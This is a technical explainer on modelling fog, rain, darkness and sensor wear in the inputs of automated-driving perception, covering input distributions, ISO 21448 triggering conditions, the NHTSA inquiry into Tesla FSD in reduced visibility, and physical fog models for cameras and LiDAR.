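# Modelling weather, lighting and sensor degradation in the inputs of machine perception

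## Why weather, light and sensor state belong in the input distribution

Modelling weather, lighting and sensor degradation means describing, in a form a computer can use, how fog, rain, darkness, glare, dirt or wear change the data a machine's sensors record. The main application is the automated vehicle, whose perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings that its planning software uses to steer and brake. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual output of perception as a list of objects, one for each road user nearby. Possible errors in the list include underestimating a cyclist's speed, labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist, and leaving someone out altogether.

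Engineers build most perception software by training neural networks on labelled recordings, so its behaviour depends heavily on its input data. Those data depend on what is in the road, the air between the road and the sensor, the light, and how clean the lens is.

In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software FSD, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, and it has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA suspects that when visibility drops, the software fails to detect its own degraded state and so fails to warn the driver properly. The agency's file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators were still requesting data from Tesla in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, so the cause has not been established.

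### What cameras, LiDAR and radar record

A camera's lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels, a colour filter lets each pixel measure red, green or blue, and a processor assembles the readings into an image. The image is detailed but contains no direct measurement of distance.

LiDAR supplies its own light by sending out laser pulses. The most common design times how long each pulse takes to return. A pulse that returns after a third of a microsecond has travelled about 100 metres, so the object is about 50 metres away. Pulses sent in many directions produce a point cloud, a set of 3D positions. Radar sends out radio waves about four millimetres long and measures the distance, direction and speed of whatever reflects them, but it captures shapes in much less detail than LiDAR.

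When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a clear day, clean sensors record a sharp figure in the camera image, a cluster of LiDAR points and a radar reflection. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues how worse conditions affect each sensor. In fog, the camera image of the same scene loses contrast. The fog scatters the laser light, so LiDAR's range shrinks, the points thin out, and some false ones may appear. Radar data stay nearly the same.

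Darkness and mud can change the sensor data even when the pedestrian has not moved. At night, the camera image is dark and noisy, with glare around any headlights, while LiDAR works as well as it does at noon because it doesn't rely on daylight. Mud on the camera lens hides or blurs the same patch of every image until someone wipes it off, and mud on the LiDAR's window blocks the laser in some directions.

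*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites evidence that fog and rain have a negligible effect on radar. Possenti and colleagues agree that radar is resilient in poor visibility, but they also list dirt and water on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna, as a cause of weakened signals. Both can be right, since fog in the air and a wet film on the sensor are different conditions. Radar also cannot simply replace the other sensors when they degrade, because it provides only coarse geometry (*ObsDriveBench*, 2026).

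### From pixels to scenes and conditions

The input distribution is the probability distribution of the sensor data that a perception system receives in use. The probability of one piece of data x, such as a camera image, is p(x). If engineers knew p(x), they could calculate how often a detector would fail in service by running it on every possible x and adding up the probabilities of those on which it fails.

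Developers cannot know the input distribution at the level of pixels. A black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹²⁰. For a colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels, with 256 brightness values for each colour, the number of possible versions has more than six million digits. A fleet can record only a tiny fraction of these, and almost every image it records will occur exactly once, so developers cannot estimate the distribution by counting how often each image occurs.

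Neural networks can learn probability densities over complicated data, which makes the problem somewhat easier. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (Halin, Piérard and colleagues, 2024) used such networks on simulated driving images, but they estimated a distribution over six weather parameters given an image, rather than a distribution over images. Even so, all nine models were overconfident, meaning that the true weather fell outside the predicted range too often. A perfectly learned distribution over images, p(x), would assign a number to each image, but it would have no fog variable that a safety engineer could change to see what happens if next winter is foggier.

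The solution is to describe the world in terms that people can measure and treat the pixels as dependent on those terms. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) starts from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, times and other circumstances for which engineers design a driving system. The paper places a distribution over those circumstances in human terms, such as weather and types of road user. Each sensor then has its own data distribution, which depends on the first.

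The ODD specifies which conditions a system may operate in, but not how often each one occurs. "Motorways, daylight, no snow" rules out snow but leaves open whether there is fog one hour in a hundred or one in ten. The permitted conditions are also hard to define. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the task extremely challenging for complex systems and proposes deriving the ODD from data.

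In symbols, the input distribution becomes a mixture:

p(x) = ∬ p(x | s, c) p(s, c) ds dc

Here s is a scene, meaning the road and the objects and people on it at one moment. The condition c is the state of the weather, light and sensor, in practice a list of values such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, sky brightness and the share of the lens covered by mud. The double integral adds up the contributions of every scene under every condition. With a finite number of cases, it is a weighted sum.

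The first factor, p(x | s, c), is the probability of recording the data x from scene s under condition c. It is a distribution because the same scene and condition can produce different data, as raindrops land in different places and electronic noise varies from frame to frame. To specify it, engineers must work out how a condition changes the data and how that change grows with the condition's strength, mostly through optics, electronics and careful measurement.

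The second factor, p(s, c), is the probability of meeting that scene and that condition together. Scenes vary with the weather, since a snowstorm changes who is out on the road, and conditions depend on one another, as darkness and ice do. This probability has to be estimated from weather records, traffic counts and the places where the vehicles drive, because it cannot be derived from physics. Two operators with identical vehicles, one in a desert and one in a foggy valley, can have the same first factor but very different second factors.

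The variable c includes the state of the sensor as well as the weather because, as Abrecht and colleagues observe, an ageing sensor shifts the distribution of its data even if the world outside stays the same. If c covered only weather and light, p(x | s, c) would drift as vehicles got older, and nobody could reuse last year's measurements of it. If c also includes wear, ageing instead changes how often worn states occur. Safety standards treat wear and weather separately, although both alter the data a detector receives. Possenti and colleagues assign worn hardware to ISO 26262, the standard for component faults, and weather to ISO 21448, whose triggering conditions can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault.

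The formula goes from condition to data, and inferring the condition from the data is risky. Halin and colleagues show two simulated images that look almost identical although their weather settings were very different. A third image, generated from the average of the two sets of settings, looked like neither. So it may not be possible to tell the condition from a single image, and any estimate of how often it rains that relies on sorting camera images by appearance will have the same ambiguity.

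### Corruptions, intensity and severity

A corruption is a computed change to clean sensor data that imitates a condition. In terms of the mixture, it is a model of p(x | s, c). Engineers take a recording made in clear daylight, apply a fog corruption, and treat the result as a sample of what the sensor would have recorded there in fog. They therefore don't have to record the same street and pedestrian again in real fog.

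*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave an early formal statement of this idea. It defines a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over a set of corruptions, each weighted by a probability that approximates its real-world frequency. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels to ordinary photographs, but its score omits the frequencies. For each type, the score adds up a classifier's errors at all five levels with equal weight and divides the total by that of a baseline network. It then averages the results over the 15 types. The score can rank classifiers, but it does not estimate how often one would fail on an actual road.

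Leaving a sensor's data unaltered in simulated bad weather amounts to assuming that the weather does not affect that sensor. In the driving simulator CARLA, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, bad weather mainly changes the camera images, while LiDAR and radar data stay ideal. Anyone who tests a LiDAR detector in CARLA's standard fog therefore assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that fog does not affect LiDAR. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* adds its own rain and fog models but deliberately leaves radar unaltered, on the grounds that a radar model without physical validation would be speculative.

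People in this field use the word "severity" for several things, and confusing them causes errors. Intensity is the physical strength of a condition, such as rain falling at 10 millimetres per hour. A severity level is a benchmark's numbered setting, such as fog at level 3 in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich generate that fog with an algorithm for random textures, so level 3 does not correspond to any particular visibility in metres. Levels also do not carry over between tools. ImageNet-C has five levels and the toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released has four, so level 4 is the second-highest in ImageNet-C but the highest in the toolkit.

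Harm severity is how badly people could be injured. A car that hits a pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour may kill them, while one that bumps a bollard at walking pace probably hurts nobody. Harm severity does not necessarily rise with the intensity of the condition. Dense fog in a car park, where cars move slowly, can lead to less severe harm than light drizzle on a fast road. Abrecht and colleagues use a common definition of risk as exposure multiplied by harm severity, so a rare event with severe consequences can carry as much risk as a frequent mild one.

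### Average accuracy and the mix of conditions

Suppose a detector misses 1% of vehicles in clear weather and 20% in fog. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. If q is the share of vehicles that it meets in fog, its overall miss rate is

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 20%

If a detector misses 1% of vehicles outside fog and 20% of vehicles in fog, its overall miss rate is 1.19% when 1% of vehicles are in fog. When 10% are in fog, the rate is 2.9%, more than twice as high, although the detector is the same. Vehicles in fog account for about a sixth of the misses in the first case and over two thirds in the second.

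Now add a second detector, which is slightly better in clear weather and much worse in fog.

| Share of vehicles met in fog | Detector A: misses 1% in clear weather, 20% in fog | Detector B: misses 0.8% in clear weather, 40% in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

On a test set with 1% fog, nobody could tell the two apart by their averages. In the foggy valley, B misses over half as many vehicles again as A. (The share here counts vehicles, not driving time. If traffic thins out in fog, a tenth of driving time might contain only a twentieth of the vehicles.)

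Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% when the numbers are swapped. Both scores are calculated correctly, but neither applies to Germany, where the ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs gives 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must be representative of the ODD as well as complete, and attaches a probability to each class of situation in it. Likewise, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases performance requirements on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which requires a validated ODD to sample from.

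A test set that matches real-world frequencies is a poor way to learn about rare conditions, because it contains few examples of them. If 1% of 10,000 test vehicles are in fog, the fog result rests on 100 vehicles. It is better to collect many examples in fog, measure the miss rate on them separately, and then weight it by how often fog occurs in the real world. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula, in which the expected loss in a new domain is the sum, over all contexts, of each context's probability in that domain times the loss measured in that context.

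They tested the formula on Faster R-CNN, a long-superseded general object detector, and counted the people it detected as pedestrians. They measured its misses on 10,000 US driving images, then used the formula to predict the share of pedestrians it would find in other sets of images, by day and by night. The actual share ranged from 47% to 87%, and nearly all the predictions were within five percentage points of it. The error grew to around ten points on datasets from different cameras and places, as one would expect if the change of camera had altered p(x | s, c). The formula assumes that the loss within a context stays the same across domains, but a new sensor can change that loss.

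A context that is too broad can also mislead. The 20% figure for fog is an average over thin mist and dense fog, so it will be wrong wherever the fog is denser than in the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that image brightness was the most informative feature for the detector's misses, while the dataset's weather labels, such as "rainy" or "foggy", were not among the top six. A label that covers both drizzle and a cloudburst may be too crude to be of much use, which is a reason to record intensity instead.

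Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal across the samples within each one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Five bands each for fog, rain, brightness and dirt on the lens already make 625 classes, many of which a test fleet will seldom or never encounter. O'Brien and colleagues assign the maximum loss to any context without test data. This is cautious, but as the classes get finer, more of the predicted miss rate comes from gaps in the testing and less from the detector.

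## How triggering conditions are defined and found

Engineers need a list of the conditions that matter before they can divide them into classes. For road vehicles, the vocabulary for this list comes from ISO 21448, the international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works as designed. ISO began work on the standard in 2016, released a preliminary version in 2019 and published the full version in June 2022. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard also has legal weight. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in it, and German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

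### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 describes an accident as a chain of causes. When a car drives towards a low sun, for example, the glare is the triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that starts a reaction in the system. The glare activates a functional insufficiency, which may be a limit of performance (the camera cannot pick out a dark van beside the sun) or a gap in the specification (no one specified what the car should do when glare blinds it). The car then fails to brake, which is hazardous behaviour. This creates a hazard, which can lead to harm if there is a van in the lane. Harm means injury to people, not damage to property.

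The definition of a triggering condition also includes conditions that contribute to a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable misuse. This matters for driver assistance, where one such misuse is failing to keep watching the road.

Putze and colleagues describe a less obvious case in which sheets of ice lie on the roof of a truck ahead. The car's sensors can only partly observe the truck's load, so the car keeps its usual distance when it should drop back. This omission also counts as hazardous behaviour. If the ice then slides off, it activates another insufficiency, this time in the specification, because the designers chose an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for falling loads.

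ISO 21448 covers failures that occur even though the equipment works perfectly, such as when a car misses a van because of glare. Fitting an identical new camera would change nothing. If the car misses the van because the camera's circuit board failed, the older standard, ISO 26262, applies.

The same weather can be a triggering condition for one vehicle and harmless to another. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) count an influence as a triggering condition only if it leads to a perception error and a hazard. Fog that hides a stopped car from one camera may leave enough contrast for a better camera to detect it. Every list of triggering conditions is therefore specific to one system, and a software update can add or remove entries.

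### The circle in the definitions

Putze and colleagues found that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. The standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies and hazards, but neither it nor ISO 26262 defines the term. The standard's diagrams suggest a meaning like "behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that results from a functional insufficiency activated by a triggering condition", which relies on the same three terms. The standard's central aim, the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards, therefore also lacks a clear definition.

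If two teams disagree about whether braking half a second late is hazardous behaviour, they will also disagree about whether the drizzle that caused the delay is a triggering condition.

The repair that Putze and colleagues propose is to start from harm and build the other terms on it in order:

1. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health.
2. A hazard is a potential source of harm, whatever its cause. (This is the general definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards.)
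3. Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the driving function that can lead to a hazard.
4. Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies contribute to hazardous behaviour, as in the existing text.

They also propose a formal definition of occurrence, which the standard describes only in a note, as the probability of encountering a triggering condition during operation.

With the new order, the definition is no longer circular, but "can lead to" is broad. For example, driving at 50 kilometres per hour can lead to a hazard if a child runs into the road. So engineers still have to decide, for each driving function, which behaviour is bad enough to count.

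### Working from the physics of perception

To help engineers find triggering conditions, the standard provides a list of scenario factors to start from, which it describes as non-exhaustive, and recommends two kinds of analysis. Cause tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its possible causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the vehicle as a set of control loops and looks for ways each control action could become unsafe. The standard advises using exploratory methods such as STPA when engineers do not sufficiently understand how the system interacts with its surroundings.

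Research groups have found this guidance too general to follow as a procedure. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) illustrates the problem with two systems. An expert would think of steel bridges and tin cans if a radar reported nonexistent objects on a motorway, but of weather, exhaust gases and reflections if a LiDAR slightly misplaced objects in a city. A generic list of factors doesn't show which ones to consider for a particular system.

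Xing and colleagues organise the search for triggering conditions around the path that information takes through a perception system. They split sensing into generating a signal and turning it into data, and they split recognition into extracting features and identifying the target. A full description of a triggering condition then gives its source in the environment, the stage it affects, and the effect.

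Errors arise in two ways in this scheme. In the first, physical conditions degrade the signal. Dense fog, for example, changes how light travels and reduces the image's contrast, so a pedestrian's features disappear and the algorithm fails to detect the pedestrian. In the second, the sensor data are fine but the target is hard to recognise. Xing and colleagues give the example of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's camera system did not recognise a white tractor-trailer against a bright sky. A list containing only bad weather would have missed this case, because nothing was in the air or on the lens.

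One method generates triggering conditions systematically from two ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. One ontology covers sources of influence in the traffic environment, and the other covers the stages of perception. The method links a property of a source to a perception stage that depends on it. For LiDAR, airborne particles interfere with the laser, and large ones such as snowflakes reflect it back and create false points. The colour, transparency and roughness of a surface affect how much light returns. The sensor can also miss a small, distant pothole because of the angle between neighbouring beams. For each link, the analyst assumes that the influence exceeds what the system can tolerate, then judges how likely that worst case is.

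Xing and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper and identified 87 triggering conditions. They tested 20 of them in the field, and eight made the vehicle behave riskily. This is good evidence that the method finds real problems. The 40% rate can be extended to the other 67 conditions only if the 20 were a representative sample, and the test doesn't measure how many conditions the method missed.

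The approach is also weakest for the parts of modern perception that are hardest to understand. Xing and colleagues call a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, and rely instead on the general idea that recognition fails when features such as texture, colour or shape are missing. Optics can explain why fog lowers contrast, but not why a particular neural network misses a pedestrian at one level of contrast and detects them at a slightly lower one.

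### Guide words

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) borrows the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, from chemical engineering. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant part by part and combines each physical quantity with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For "more" and "pressure", the team considers what could raise the pressure in a pipe and what would follow.

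In computer vision, the parts are the light sources, the medium between object and camera, the objects, the camera itself and the algorithm. "Less" applied to the transparency of the air leads to fog, smoke and dust. "More" applied to the brightness of a light source leads to glare. Some combinations make no sense, but others lead to situations that nobody on the team has seen, which is the main attraction of the method. Zendel and colleagues produced a checklist of more than 900 entries and used it to check which of the hazards were present in existing test sets for stereo vision.

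The grid of parts, quantities and guide words is finite, so a team can show that it has looked at every cell. But people fill in the cells, and they can miss conditions. A team might list fog and smoke under "less transparent" but forget the spray behind a lorry. A list of over 900 entries is also too long to test in full on every vehicle, so somebody must rank the entries, and a condition ranked too low can go untested.

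### Searching recordings for what the experts missed

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) check an expert-written list of triggering conditions against recorded data by looking for recordings that the list explains badly.

They express the list as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it affects. Two LiDAR experts chose seven variables: weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (something blocks the view of an object), truncation (part of the object lies outside the view) and false negatives (objects the detector missed). Weather affects road condition and illumination, which both affect reflection, and reflection affects false negatives. Occlusion and truncation affect false negatives directly. No arrow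 runs directly from weather to false negatives, which is odd for LiDAR, since fog weakens the laser in the air regardless of the road surface.

The data came from four LiDARs on the roof of a car, driven mostly on European motorways, with a neural network as the detector. Adee and colleagues used 80% of the data to learn the strength of each arrow by counting. The probability of a miss for, say, a heavily occluded object with reflections is

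number of such objects missed ÷ number of such objects

The remaining 20% served as test data. For each test object, the method takes the probability the network assigned to what actually happened and calculates a p-value, the share of outcomes in the training data that were at least as improbable. An object counts as rare if its p-value is at most 5%. About one object in twenty should be rare by chance, so the method flags any scene in which the proportion is higher. In a scene with fewer than 20 objects, a single rare one is enough, so the method will flag some scenes by chance.

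On average, the method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to review. For missed detections, the experts saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 scenes and none in 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, what the other vehicle was doing (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight times the explanation was an error in the reference labels, which is a fault in the test rather than the detector.

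Adee and colleagues then added some of the candidates to the network, relearned the probabilities and recounted the flagged scenes. If the number falls, the new network explains the data better.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
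| Road type (motorway or urban) affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The result for traffic density is plausible, because vehicles in dense traffic block the view of one another. The result for road type is weak because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. (These add up to about 200,000, although the paper elsewhere puts the data at around twenty thousand instances.)

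A better fit does not establish a cause, and Adee and colleagues accept that a third variable, missing from the network, might explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They also had to assume that rare kinds of scene appear in the test data but not in the training data. A random split makes this unlikely, because an unusual condition that occurs several times will usually appear in both sets, and the network will then have learned its effects as normal.

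Adee and colleagues also used the experts' earlier network to map detection around the car, dividing the area into cells of 20 by 10 metres, each with its own set of probabilities. The map showed better detection close to the car and slightly more misses in front of it and to its right. Unlike a single miss rate, such a map can show where a condition matters. Dense fog, for example, may hide distant cars but leave close ones visible.

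### Whether a list can be complete

None of these methods can prove that a list of triggering conditions is complete. An ontology can cover only the concepts its builders included, and a HAZOP can cover only what is in its grid. A statistical search can find only conditions that occur in the recordings, so it will miss dust storms if the fleet has never driven through one. Adee and colleagues write that their network might remain incomplete even after many rounds of revision. They add that the world may change, so a list that was sufficient when the car went on sale can later become insufficient.

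Developers can make a list of triggering conditions complete by defining its entries by their effects. For example, "anything in the air that cuts the visible range below 100 metres" includes fog, smoke, dust, spray and anything nobody thought of. A monitor that measures visible range could respond to all of them. But testers can't tell from such an entry what to put in front of the sensor, and a monitor that works in fog may fail in dust or glare. Developers therefore need lists by cause for testing and lists by effect for monitoring, and they have to check that the monitor responds to each known cause.

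Showing that unlisted triggering conditions are rare is useful, even without showing that the list is complete. If investigators examine the surprising errors from a large amount of driving and trace nearly all of them to listed conditions, unlisted conditions are probably rare on those roads. This argument depends on the investigators learning about the errors.

### Glare, fog and dust in the Tesla investigation

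The US investigation of Tesla's FSD shows how the chain applies to a real system, and how hard it can be for outsiders to establish each link. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the current stage of the investigation, EA26002, on 18 March. It puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage.

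NHTSA does not set out the case in the terms of ISO 21448, but it fits them fairly well.

| Link in the chain | What NHTSA describes or suspects |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Sun glare, fog or airborne dust |
| Functional insufficiency | Cameras see poorly, and the monitoring software does not recognise it in time |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drives on without an adequate warning to the driver |
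| Scenario in which harm can follow | Another vehicle is ahead and the driver is not ready to take over |
| Harm | One death and one injury in the nine listed crashes |

The second row contains two insufficiencies, and the investigation's focus has moved from one towards the other. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the first stage, described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The 2026 version describes a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. A camera's inability to see through dust may be unavoidable, but if the car does not detect that the camera is blinded, the driver has no reason to intervene.

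NHTSA's findings are preliminary. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the monitoring software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare, a statement NHTSA records in its summary closing the first stage. At the time of both summaries, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed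 the update or which cars had it.

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what an ISO 21448 analysis would contain. Tesla must list the visibility conditions that FSD cannot recognise and give its detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with physical measures such as visibility range where it has them. It must also state how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training and test data include. Unlike the standard, the letter uses "triggering conditions" to mean the conditions that set off the monitoring software. It excludes conditions that the car can counter itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights.

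NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asks whether a statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions" is accurate. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of the 24 answers, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the radar document. The answers about which conditions FSD cannot recognise were still due on 12 August. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the software has a safety defect.

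The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA opened an audit in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) of numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that Tesla's automated reporting receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the most serious crashes may be the most likely to go unreported.

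A crash rate for fog or glare can't be calculated from nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, because the 3.2 million are cars equipped with FSD, including any that have never been driven in thick fog with the system on. The monthly mileage requested from Tesla in the July letter is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather.

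## How fog, rain and snow are modelled

The kind of model that works for fog, rain or snow depends on the size of the particles. Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across. Light passes so many of them on its way to a camera that engineers can treat foggy air as a cloudy medium and describe its density with one number. Raindrops measure 0.1 to 10 millimetres, and a single drop or snowflake close to the sensor can be visible in the data. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) therefore consider rain significantly harder to simulate than fog.

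### Fog in a camera image

Fog removes light that is on its way from an object to the camera, and it also adds light that never came from the object. Suppose that light of brightness L passes through a thin slice of foggy air, dx metres thick. The droplets scatter a share β dx of that light out of its path. They also scatter daylight from all around into the path, which adds βA dx. The change in brightness per metre is therefore

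dL/dx = −βL + βA

Solving this equation over the whole distance from the object to the camera gives the standard fog model, often known as Koschmieder's law:

I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

- I is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image.
- J is the brightness of the same pixel in clear air.
- d is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- β is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the air removes light from the beam.
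- t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it.

The value of t falls from 1 for an object right in front of the lens, where the fog changes nothing, to nearly 0 for a very distant one, where the pixel takes on the brightness of the fog.

The extinction coefficient is hard to picture, so people usually give the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance at which t falls to 5%. Setting exp(−β × MOR) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

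MOR = ln(20)/β = 2.996/β ≈ 3/β

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which introduced a foggy version of the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, uses this conversion. Meteorologists define fog as an MOR below one kilometre, so β in fog is at least 0.003 per metre.

A dense fog with β = 0.06 per metre has an MOR of 3/0.06 = 50 metres. For a pedestrian 25 metres away, t = exp(−0.06 × 25) = exp(−1.5), or about 22%. If the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the wall behind has 0.5 and the fog has 0.8, then the coat comes out at 0.64 in the foggy image and the wall at 0.73. The fog makes both brighter but shrinks the difference between them from 0.4 to 0.09, about 22% of its original value.

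If the pedestrian and the wall are 100 metres away, the difference shrinks to 0.001. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness steps, each about 0.004 wide, so rounding erases the pedestrian. The label usually stays in the dataset. Mohamed and Huang (2026), for instance, kept all the original object labels when they added fog to clear images in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. A detector can then score lower for missing someone the image no longer shows.

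### Where the depth and the colour of the fog come from

A clear recording supplies J, and the engineer chooses β. The distance d must be measured or estimated separately for every pixel, using two cameras side by side, LiDAR points with the gaps between them filled in, or a neural network that works from a single image. All of these methods make errors, which appear as holes and sudden jumps in the fog, as *SynFog* (2024) notes of Foggy Cityscapes. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoided these errors by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where the exact distances are known, but the streets are then artificial too.

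Mohamed and Huang chose Depth Pro, which estimates depth from one image, for their fog simulator, Clear2Fog. Its typical error on a standard test was 3.9 metres, against 1.9 metres for Marigold-DC, which fills in the gaps between LiDAR points. But the test covers only distances up to 120 metres. In an example street scene, Marigold-DC placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 metres away, so simulated fog would have left the sky much too clear. Depth Pro placed the sky more than two kilometres away, where any fog hides it completely.

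An error in depth has the same effect as an error in fog density, because t depends only on β times d. Depth Pro's distances were off by 15% on average. If they were all 15% too long, an engineer who asked for an MOR of 50 metres would get fog with an MOR of 43 metres.

Simulators must also estimate the atmospheric light A. They often sample it from the brightest hazy part of the picture, but in a photograph taken on a clear day that may be a white building or blue sky. Sampling blue sky makes the fog blue, which is unrealistic because fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang sample only pixels more than a kilometre away, limit the brightness to a range they measured in over 2,000 real daytime fog images, and make the result grey. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people found their fog more realistic than an older simulator's 93% of the time. Detectors pre-trained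 on the two kinds of fog nevertheless did about equally well in real fog, so the differences people noticed seem to matter little for pre-training.

### Fog in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way to the object and on the way back, so the share of the pulse that survives is exp(−2βd) instead of exp(−βd). In fog with an MOR of 50 metres, a pulse that hits a pedestrian 25 metres away travels through 50 metres of fog, and 5% of it survives.

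| Extinction coefficient β (per metre) | MOR | Light surviving 25 m to a camera | Laser pulse surviving 25 m out and 25 m back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1,000 m | 93% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 78% | 61% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 61% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 47% | 22% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 22% | 5% |

The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air. Suppose a LiDAR can only just detect an object at 120 metres on a clear day. In the densest fog in the table, the object's echo is equally strong at the distance d where d × exp(0.06d) = 120, which is about 26 metres.

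Fog also produces false points, because the droplets reflect some of the pulse straight back to the sensor. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model both effects. They start from a scan recorded in clear weather and process each point as follows:

1. They multiply the point's measured intensity by exp(−2βd), which gives the strength of the object's echo in fog.
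2. They calculate the echo from the droplets at every 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object, and take the strongest value. This usually lies close to the car, because distant droplets return very little light.
3. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays where it was, with a lower intensity.
4. If the droplets' echo is stronger, the point moves to the distance of that echo. A random factor between a half and two then varies the distance, since otherwise all the false points would lie on a neat circle around the car.

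This explains why false points appeared on only one side of the road in a real foggy scan. That side was open land, with nothing near enough to return a stronger echo than the fog droplets. On the other side, a hill was close enough to return a strong echo. The simulation produced a similar half circle of false points in a clear scene with a similar layout.

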